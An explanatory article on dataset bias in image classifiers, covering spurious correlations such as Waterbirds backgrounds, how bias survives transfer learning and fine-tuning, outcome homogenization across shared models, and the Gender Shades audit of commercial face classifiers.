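# Bias in a training dataset discovered after deployment, and whether it can be removed from a trained deep network

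## What is a biased training dataset, and how does the bias get into a network?

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns its task. For a model that recognises images, each example is a photograph paired with a label, the answer the model should give. Dataset bias is a regularity, gap or labelling error in the collection that makes the model treat some cases or people worse than it should. Developers often discover it only after the model is in use and other firms have built products on it. They must then decide whether to repair or replace the model, and the choice depends on how the bias affected the model during training.

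Most of the research concerns convolutional networks, which became the standard design for recognising images after the success of one of them, AlexNet, in 2012. Transformers, a newer design, have since replaced them in some uses.

### How a convolutional network learns

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of numbers called a filter, typically three by three, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each of the filter's nine numbers, called weights, by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 all down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is zero over a patch of even brightness, and 27 over a patch with a brightness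 of 0 on the left and 9 on the right. This filter therefore detects vertical edges, and it detects them anywhere in the image because the network uses the same nine weights at every position.

The outputs form new grids, which the next layer filters. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and shapes made from these, and the deepest to things as specific as a beak or a stretch of water. These responses are the network's learned features, and nobody specifies them in advance. The network eventually reduces the picture to a list of numbers called an embedding. In ResNet-50, the network used in most of the bird experiments described below, the list has 2,048 entries. For each possible answer, the last layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The network then chooses the answer with the highest score.

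Training sets the weights. They start out random or, more often in practice, come from a network that someone has already trained on other pictures. The developer chooses a loss function, which gives a high number when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. The training program runs a small batch of images through the network, computes the loss, works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter that loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The quantity it drives down is an average over all n examples:

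average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for an image, y for its label and ℓ for the loss on one example. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula does not distinguish a core feature, the part of the image that determines the right answer, from something that merely tends to accompany it. If using water in the background lowers the average loss, training shifts the weights to use it.

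### Three kinds of dataset bias

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the true answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite a medical case in which convolutional networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans. A token identifies the hospital, so if one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, the token helps predict the label even though it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

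Under-representation means that the dataset holds too few examples of some group or kind of object for the model to learn it well. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces that researchers use to train networks to tell blond hair from dark. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, or 0.85%, show blond men. CelebA also gives the network a shortcut, which is a second kind of bias, because about 98% of the men in the training set are not blond and a male face therefore predicts dark hair. The two kinds can also occur separately. For example, a dataset with few men of any hair colour would teach the network little about men without giving it a shortcut.

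Bias can also come from wrong labels. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, were mislabeled. The rate ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in five classes more than 90% of the pictures were mislabeled. Training uses wrong labels in the same way as correct ones, so a network that learns one of these classes well has learned the annotators' mistake.

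*Salient Object Detection* (2014) uses an older vocabulary, taken from the vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, that sorts biases by the mistake the collectors made. Selection bias is a preference for certain kinds of picture, capture bias is a habit of composition such as putting the object in the centre, and negative set bias is a lack of variety in the pictures that do not show the object. These terms are useful for assembling a new dataset, but what the training program received matters more for repairing an existing network.

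Some unfairness does not come from the dataset. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a route-planning system that improves traffic flow across a city but deprives one neighbourhood's shops of customers by sending pedestrians elsewhere. Every map and travel time in its data could be correct. The harm comes from what the operator asked the system to optimise and from how many people follow its advice, so a cleaner dataset would not prevent it. Ferrara also mentions a credit model that rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data record decades of redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole districts. In that case the bias is in the data, so correcting the data or the model is at least the right kind of remedy.

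### The Waterbirds dataset

Real datasets mix these problems in unknown proportions, which makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a dataset with a spurious correlation of known strength. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection, which included an exact outline of each bird, and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background and 5% on the other.

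Bird and background together define four groups, a group being a set of examples that share a label and an attribute.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Later papers differ on which size belongs to which group. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 1,057 as the number of landbirds on land, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) prints a table with the same swap. The original paper's figures show that 1,057 is the number of waterbirds on water. It identifies the smallest group as the 56 waterbirds on land and says that 5% of all waterbirds are on land. Of the other three sizes, only 1,057 fits that percentage, since 56 out of 1,113 (56 + 1,057) is 5.0%. *ExMap* (2024) and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*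 (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) give the same sizes as the table above.

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%. It is wrong on all 240 images in the two small groups.

The average loss barely registers this failure. One can rewrite the average over images as a weighted sum over groups, in which each group's weight is its share of the dataset:

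average loss = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land)

Each bracket is the mean loss within that group. If the loss simply counts mistakes, classifying all 56 waterbirds on land correctly adds 1.2 percentage points to average accuracy. Raising accuracy on landbirds on land by two points corrects 70 images, which adds more. A rule that uses only the bird and is right 94% of the time on any background would be far more useful than the background rule, but its average accuracy would still be lower.

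A large network, however, has millions of weights and can fit all 4,795 training images, including the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly, but on new images it scored only 60.0% in its worst group, against 97.3% on average. The network most likely memorised the 240 exceptions one by one and used the background for everything else. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights, strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, average accuracy on the training images was still 97.6%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7%.

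A network may learn the background instead of the bird because backgrounds fill most of the picture and, as Roder and Schweighofer note, tend to have simple features. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the harm a spurious correlation does depends on how often it holds, how easily the network can learn the irrelevant attribute, and how hard the intended task is. To quantify this harm, they trained one network in the ordinary way and a second with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, then measured how much better the second predicted the labels of the worst group. Adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds images shrank the difference, while adding noise to the birds enlarged it. Bias of this kind therefore depends on both the dataset and the network, and the same skewed pictures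 could do less harm to a network that learned to recognize birds more easily.

Waterbirds also contains a bias that its makers did not intend. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds are labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) counts three such species. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, though it correctly marks the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird. All three mislabeled species have "tern" in their names, and the tern is on the original list of seabirds, so a careless text search may have caused the errors.

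Wrong labels do the most damage in the smallest groups, where there are few other images to offset them. A meadowlark on a forest background, labelled "waterbird", falls in the smallest group, and a network that correctly answers "landbird" is marked wrong. *MaskTune* corrected the labels, removed pictures that showed more than one bird, and measured a worst-group score of 80.8% for ordinary training, up from 60% on the original dataset. Part of what looked like reliance on the background may therefore have been labelling error. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) treats wrong labels concentrated in small groups as a separate problem, and simulates them at rates of up to 60%.

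Even so, Waterbirds remains one of the better tests available. Bell and colleagues compared it with other benchmarks and found that it separates good methods from bad and ranks them consistently with similar datasets, which several other benchmarks fail to do. They also found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++, so a method that works on Waterbirds may not work on other datasets.

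Models other than convolutional networks also have this weakness. Roder and Schweighofer gave the Waterbirds test pictures to Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text and had not been trained on the dataset, and told it to ignore the background. It was right on 86.5% of the pictures overall and 70.6% in its worst group. *SpurLens* (2025) also found gaps in several models of this type, but cautioned that a bird pasted onto a strange background may confuse such a model simply because the picture looks artificial.

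### Two measures of the bias

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Classifying the Waterbirds training images by background alone gives an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

The false positive rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model wrongly says yes, counting only the cases where the true answer is no. It suits systems in which a wrong "yes" does the harm, such as a false accusation or a needless treatment. Bell and colleagues mention hate-speech detectors that respond to dialect and consequently raise a disproportionate share of false alarms. Suppose a model looks for pneumonia in 1,000 X-rays from two places:

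| Patients | X-rays | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital, pneumonia | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| City hospital, healthy | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Rural clinic, pneumonia | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Rural clinic, healthy | 150 | 120 | 80% |

The model is right on 915 X-rays, so its average accuracy is 91.5%. Its worst-group accuracy is 70%, for the clinic's pneumonia patients. It wrongly reports pneumonia in 20 of the hospital's 400 healthy patients (5%) and 30 of the clinic's 150 (20%), so the false positive rate gap is 15 percentage points. Here, worst-group accuracy reflects missed disease and the gap reflects false alarms, so a repair could improve one without changing the other. A stricter standard, equalized odds, requires equal true positive rates as well as equal false positive rates, so the model would also have to catch the same share of real cases at the hospital and the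 clinic.

These figures are imprecise for small groups. With only 50 patients, an observed accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 83%. Ferrara therefore argues that auditors should test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, instead of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers test their models before release, usually by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the part set aside. This catches a network that has merely memorised its examples, but it misses a spurious correlation because a random sample of a skewed collection has the same skew. If developers held back a fifth of the Waterbirds training images, the 959 test pictures would include about 37 landbirds on water and 11 waterbirds on land, and the background rule would again score about 95%.

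CelebA's official test set has 180 blond men among its 19,962 faces, or 0.9%, nearly the same share as in training. A network that classified all 180 as dark-haired would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Sometimes a dataset contains none of the cases that would reveal its bias. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) uses a collection of skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. A random sample of that collection therefore can't be used to test how a network classifies a malignant lesion next to a patch. To get such images, the researchers had to add patches to malignant ones, 60 for validation and 479 for testing.

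Sagawa and colleagues deliberately avoided the problem, which was possible only because they controlled how the pictures were made. Their test set divides each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each, so the background rule is right exactly half the time. But when they report average accuracy, they weight the four groups by their shares of the training set, which raises the rule's accuracy to 95%. Roder and Schweighofer use the unweighted figure, so two papers can report different averages for the same network on the same pictures.

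Images from a shared source also share traces that nobody would think to check. Torralba and Efros showed years ago that a simple classifier could tell, well above chance, which of twelve datasets a picture came from. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) revisit a modern version of this task that uses three large web collections. A deep network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, a network with only 7,000 weights 72.4%, and human experts 45.4%. They trace much of the networks' accuracy to image resolution, which leaves faint marks even after every picture has been resized to the same dimensions. When they grouped the pictures by content alone, the datasets became almost indistinguishable. These experiments show that a network can learn such marks, but they do not prove that a bird or pneumonia classifier uses them. A test set from the same source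 will contain the marks too.

Faulty labels go undetected in much the same way. If the same annotators labelled the training and test pictures, the test marks a network as correct when it reproduces their mistakes. A developer who suspects that a network performs poorly on some group can measure this only with group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. An ordinary test set records only the right answers.

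Once a network is deployed, its inputs no longer come from the same source as its training data. The pneumonia networks did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied their training data but failed at new hospitals, which used different scanners and tokens.

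## How does the bias spread when a model is reused?

A network can also carry a bias into a different task, in a product whose makers have never seen the original data. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Supply Chains* that most AI developers no longer build their systems entirely in-house. Many have too little data to train an accurate network from scratch, so they start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has already trained on a large dataset. Whether the original bias reaches the finished product depends on what the developer reuses and what it changes.

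### Routes of reuse

Bias spreads most directly when a developer downloads a model's weights. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a chain with only two parts, a base model such as ResNet-152 (a deeper relative of ResNet-50) and a dataset from the field where the developer wants to use it. The developer usually replaces the last layer, since the new task has different answers, and then fine-tunes the network by training it further on the new pictures. The developer can let every weight change, or freeze the weights in the earlier layers and train only the new last layer. Freezing takes less computation, but it keeps all the features the original model learned.

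Developers often share the models they adapt, and others adapt them again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing them. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantized ones, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. The most downloaded model on the platform was an image classifier that detects explicit pictures. If websites use it for moderation, as Laufer and colleagues suppose, a group whose harmless photographs it wrongly flags could face the same error on many sites.

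A developer can also reuse only a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes from each input. A hospital group could run all its scans through one network, store the embeddings, and let each department train its own last layer on them. This is mathematically the same as freezing every earlier layer, so each department's classifier can use only the information about a scan that its embedding contains.

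A customer using a paid interface sends in a picture or a text and gets back an answer, while the model's weights stay with the supplier. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered public reports of ties among about 9,700 organisations, and some of this access passes through intermediary companies. ByteDance, for example, reached OpenAI's language models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, and IBM rented models from OpenAI when its clients' applications needed a larger one. A customer at the end of such a chain cannot retrain the model or control its updates, which, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, can break products built on it.

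Finally, a developer can train a new network on an existing model's answers. This passes on the model's mistakes, even though it doesn't pass on its weights. The first Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues was right on only 60% of new images in its worst group. If a developer used it to label new photographs, about four in ten from that group would get the wrong label, and the spurious correlation would become labelling errors in the new network's training data.

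### What gets left behind

The training data often stay with the original developer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers disclosed available training data. By 2025 the share had fallen to 39%. Users who download the other models cannot inspect the original images, count the blond men among them, look for hospital tokens or obtain group labels.

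On Hugging Face, a model's main documentation is its model card, which describes the model's uses, performance and risks. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. Over successive generations of derived models, the cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A warning on the original card may therefore be missing two generations later, even though the weights that prompted it are still in the model.

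Developers can also misjudge their own position in the supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues note that a developer generally knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers, and seldom anyone beyond. A developer might buy a pretrained network and, separately, a dataset for fine-tuning. If that dataset draws on the same images as the network's original training set, the finished model may be overconfident on them, and the developer has no reason to check.

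Asking each supplier to explain its part of the system is an inadequate substitute. Hopkins and colleagues studied explanations that estimate how a small change in each input would alter the output. When each company can examine only its own model and must combine its explanation with those it receives, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small networks and artificial data, the combined explanations became less accurate as chains grew longer and wider. A rejected job applicant who followed such an explanation would have to change more than necessary to get a different answer.

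### Why clean data can leave a bias in place

Fine-tuning may not correct a bias that the original network learned, even when the new data is carefully chosen. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) show why in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, using a linear classifier, a model with no hidden layers.

With two features, such a classifier computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and turns the score into a probability p, using the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The correct label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. After each example, training changes the weights as follows, where η is a small number that sets the step size:

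new weights = old weights − η × (p − y) × (x₁, x₂)

The term η × (p − y) is a single number, so every update is a multiple of the input. If a feature is zero in that input, its weight does not change.

Suppose the original training produced the weights (1, 2). The first feature is a sign of disease and the second is the strength of a hospital token in the corner of the scan. A clinic whose scans have no tokens fine-tunes the model, so x₂ is always 0. Its first scan is (1, 0), from a healthy patient. The score is 1 and p is 0.73, so with η = 1 the weights become

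(1, 2) − 0.73 × (1, 0) = (0.27, 2)

In the clinic's patients the first feature indicates health, and after many more scans the weights reach (−3, 2). The model now gives the scan (1, 0) a 5% probability of disease, which is what the clinic wants. But a scan with the same first feature from a hospital that uses tokens, such as (1, 2), scores −3 + 4 = 1, and the probability rises to 73%. The clinic would never discover this from its own test pictures, because they contain no tokens either.

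The argument also applies to combinations of features. If a direction in feature space is at right angles to every new input, fine-tuning doesn't change the weights along it. Such directions always exist when the new dataset has fewer examples than features. For example, 500 pictures with 2,048 features each span at most 500 independent directions, so the weights stay the same along at least 1,548 others.

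A large w₂ falls, however, if the new data contain tokens equally often on healthy and diseased patients. The model gives confident false alarms on healthy patients with tokens, and each one pushes the weight down. Diseased patients with tokens push it up only slightly, because the model already gives them a high probability of disease.

Many training programs also shrink every weight a little at each step, which slowly reduces an inherited bias. With a step size of 0.01 and a shrinkage setting of 0.0005, 10,000 steps would reduce w₂ from 2 to about 1.9.

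In a deep network, the same rule holds for each layer and its inputs. But those inputs come from earlier layers, which may also be changing, so directions absent from the inputs at the start can appear later. Fine-tuning all the layers may therefore alter a bias even when the new pictures never show the cue behind it. The theory doesn't guarantee that the bias will change or that it will survive, so experiments are needed to find out.

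### Experiments with planted and natural biases

Salman and colleagues first created a bias deliberately by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) on the altered dataset, then fine-tuned it for other tasks using pictures without squares. Next, they added the square to test pictures that the network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer became wrong. Because a square can also cause mistakes by covering part of the picture, they compared the results with those of a second network trained on unaltered ImageNet pictures.

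The researchers then tested biases that resemble real ones. They trained a network on pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, choosing ones where people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of cats and dogs without people. In another test, they trained a network to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women from CelebA. They fine-tuned this network on women only, half of them old.

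In the last experiments, they tested biases they had noticed in an ordinary ImageNet network instead of planting their own. Such a network tends to label a picture "tennis ball" when it contains a yellow circle and "chainlink fence" when it contains a criss-cross pattern. They fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that include neither tennis balls nor fences, and laid the circle or the pattern over the test pictures.

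| Bias in the original network | Data for fine-tuning | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | Various tasks, no squares | Bias remained | Remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Partly remained | Removed |
| People beside dogs | Cats and dogs without people | Remained | Remained |
| Men look "old", women "young" | Women only, balanced by age | Remained | Remained |
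| Yellow circle, fence pattern | CIFAR-10 | Remained | Remained |

The CIFAR-10 result is the most worrying for ordinary users of pretrained models, since nobody had tampered with the pretraining data. The circle and the pattern shifted the predictions of Salman and colleagues' fine-tuned networks toward particular classes, but not those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a shortage of new data does not explain the shift.

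Balanced data was also not enough to remove a known bias. When Salman and colleagues added equal numbers of old and young men to the CelebA fine-tuning set and trained only the last layer, the network still tended to classify men as old. According to the paper's main text, half of this set was men, but according to its appendix, the plotted results come from a set with 20% men, which would be a weaker test.

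Putting the yellow square on more of the original pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but did not consistently make the fine-tuned networks more sensitive. A supplier's estimate of how strong a correlation was in its data may therefore be of little use in predicting how much of it remains after fine-tuning. ResNet-18 may also be more susceptible to the bias than other architectures. When Salman and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test of the yellow square with other architectures and trained all the layers, every one seemed to resist the square better than ResNet-18 had. With frozen layers, the bias still passed on in all of them.

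### When fine-tuning overwrites the bias

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. To create a biased starting point, they trained a ResNet-50 to classify CelebA faces as male or female. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures for each attribute, and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

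For seven of the 11 attributes, the network pretrained on gender ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three networks. For earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, it was more biased than all three. Inherited bias mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data and when it was harder to learn than gender. The difference between starting points vanished with about 512 new pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

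Wang and Russakovsky then tried to reduce the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one experiment they started from MoCo, a widely used network pretrained on images without labels. They set up the eyebags task so that half the pictures showed women, but women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The fine-tuned network wrongly reported eyebags far more often in men. They raised women's share of the people with eyebags in the training pictures to 30% and then 40%, keeping the number of pictures at 1,024 and leaving the test set at 20%.

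They measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen face with eyebags gets a higher score than a randomly chosen face without them, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, a negative gap means more false positives among men.

| Women's share of people with eyebags, in training | AUC, new pictures | Gap, new pictures | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
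|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

The two columns on the right show a cheaper method for developers who cannot collect more pictures, which is to give some of the existing ones more weight in the loss. At 30%, this reduced the gap less than new pictures did, but it still cut the gap by about a quarter and barely affected the AUC.

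These results are encouraging, but not all of the original gap came from MoCo. Eyebags and gender were also correlated in the fine-tuning data, and weakening that correlation would have reduced the bias of any network, however it was pretrained. The small drop in AUC at 40% is also hard to interpret. Most people with eyebags in the test set are men, as in the original training set, so a network that relies on gender scores higher there than it would on data without that correlation.

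Similar changes also helped when the bias came from under-representation. Wang and Russakovsky took a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, and fine-tuned it on only 128 pictures to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically more diverse collection. When 10% of these pictures came from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 8.4% of the time, against 13.1% for a network pretrained on more diverse images. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. Its accuracy was still poor, but the gain shows that a few relevant pictures can matter more than the choice of pretrained model.

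Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their conclusion differs from that of Salman and colleagues because the latter froze layers. This can only be part of the explanation, since several of the biases in the earlier experiments also survived when all the layers could change. Freezing layers does not always prevent correction, either. Kirichenko and colleagues overcame spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer, though with far more data. The linear example suggests another reason. Most of the fine-tuning sets that Salman and colleagues used did not contain the cue, whether that was a person beside a dog, a man or a tennis ball. Wang and Russakovsky's pictures showed both men and women, so training could correct whatever weight the network gave to gender. When Salman and colleagues spread yellow squares over all the classes and trained every layer, the resulting bias disappeared too.

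A developer should therefore include a suspicious feature in the new data, equally often with each possible answer, rather than leave it out. But that requires knowing what the feature is and labelling the pictures for it, and the supplier's documentation may cover neither.

### Can the supplier's tests predict the outcome?

It would save a lot of work if a supplier could measure or repair the bias once, before release. Hopkins and colleagues tested the effect of such a repair with more than 10,000 ResNet-18 models trained on a rebalanced version of Waterbirds. In the supplier's role, they trained the base models with a penalty for treating birds on land and water backgrounds differently. In the developer's role, they then fine-tuned the last layer with a penalty of the same general kind. The developer could undo the supplier's fairness, but the supplier's penalty still affected the result.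 The stronger it was, the more accuracy the developer had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The supplier's type of penalty also mattered more than the developer's. All the earlier layers were frozen during fine-tuning, so a developer who retrained the whole network might have more freedom.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) asked whether more biased pretrained models lead to more biased systems when reused. They studied 29 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and often serves as the visual part of larger systems. They measured each version's bias on attributes such as gender and skin tone, built systems from it that answer questions about images or write captions for them, and measured the bias again. Across 28 comparisons, they found no consistent relationship between bias before and after adaptation. A version that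 did better on one group than another before adaptation did not reliably do so afterwards.

Their explanation is that adapting each CLIP version to a language model whose weights stay frozen pushes the versions toward similar embeddings, so the original differences between them fade. The first measurement also depended on which images were used. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole image collection had the highest on pictures of guitars.

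This is good evidence against choosing a pretrained model by its bias score alone, but it does not prove that bias fails to transfer. A correlation across models shows only whether the more biased pretrained models tend to produce the more biased finished systems. If all 29 models passed on roughly the same prejudice from similar web data, the correlation could be near zero even though every finished system was biased. With only 29 models, a rank correlation also has to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could miss weak relationships.

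Fine-tuning can also make a bias worse. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) adapted RETFound, a transformer pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age. One dataset, PAPILA, has only 420 eyes, and its healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, so a model can easily use age as a shortcut. Sharma retrained the last four of the network's 24 blocks of layers three times, each from a different random starting point.

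The overall AUC hardly changed, from 0.826 with all the original layers frozen to between 0.827 and 0.837 after fine-tuning. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. These patients did not have glaucoma, so its higher frequency in old age cannot explain the increase. When Sharma compared only patients of similar age, the AUC fell from about 0.78 before fine-tuning to between 0.72 and 0.74 after it, a loss that the overall AUC did not show.

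On ODIR-5K, a set of 6,713 eye images in which age and glaucoma are only weakly linked, the same procedure raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the gain held up among patients of similar age. The correlation with age in eyes without glaucoma rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. ODIR-5K is both larger and less skewed than PAPILA, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference limited the increase. Either way, a clinic could not have predicted the effect of its own 420 images from a report by RETFound's makers that found no bias.

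### One model, many products

A shared model can also change who is affected by errors. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one applicant is rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1). If they use the same model and cut-off, all three reject the same 100 people. Both cases produce 300 wrongful rejections, and an audit of any one employer would show the same 10% error rate.

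In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad results from every decision-maker. They proposed that this is more likely when decision-makers share components, and tested this on standard fairness datasets. Sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. An audit that compares only groups, such as men with women or one hospital with another, could therefore miss most of the effect. Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results for both images and text, and these depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. This fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which models with the same starting point developed quite different biases.

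Kleinberg and Raghavan raised this concern before that study, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where they described applicants who could be locked out of a whole market because every employer or lender uses one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises this risk. A shared algorithm makes exclusion worse only if its errors overlap more than those of the decisions it replaces. The example assumes that the three employers make independent mistakes, but human recruiters who read the same CV and share the same prejudices may also reject the same people.

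It is also unclear how many products share a common ancestor. Among 1,204 companies with reported ties involving AI models, Cen and colleagues found that the most connected 10% held about 85% of the ties. However, their search started from 36 large model providers and counted reported relationships, not sales or users. Longpre and colleagues found that downloads of open models have become less concentrated. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. The share from developers outside the top 20 has since grown from about 20% to more than half, even when downloads of an adapted model are counted toward the model it came from.

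Separate models can still share training data, and Bommasani and colleagues found the more reliable effect when they did. A company that changes supplier to escape a bias could get a different network trained on the same pictures.

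## How is the bias found once the model is in use?

A customer who cannot see a model's training pictures can still send it new ones and count its mistakes. An audit counts the mistakes separately for each group and is often run by someone other than the developer. It requires only the model's answers, so it works on a paid interface as well as on a downloaded network. But an audit can compare only the groups the auditor thought to define, so researchers have also developed ways to search for biases that nobody has named.

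### The steps of an audit

The best-known audit is dated, but it shows each step clearly. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female.

An auditor begins by choosing which groups to compare. Buolamwini and Gebru divided people by gender, by skin type and by both together, because a problem that affects one combination can look much smaller in a broader group. Microsoft's service misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of people with darker skin, but 20.8% of women with darker skin. The researchers used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours.

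The auditor then needs images labeled by group. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, included only 22 women with darker skin (4.4%). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker.

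Mistakes in group labels can hide a bias. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% in one group and 2% in another of the same size. If the auditor mistakenly puts a tenth of each group into the other, the measured rates are 18.2% and 3.8%, and the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14.4.

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold changes every group's error rate, often by different amounts, so the auditor should choose the threshold before looking at the results, normally the one that customers use. After *Gender Shades*, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, but it had counted only answers that its service gave with at least 99% confidence. The error rate was 16.97% in an outside test in August 2018 that counted every answer.

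With these choices made, the auditor runs the images through the model and computes each group's error rate. These were the results in 2017:

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

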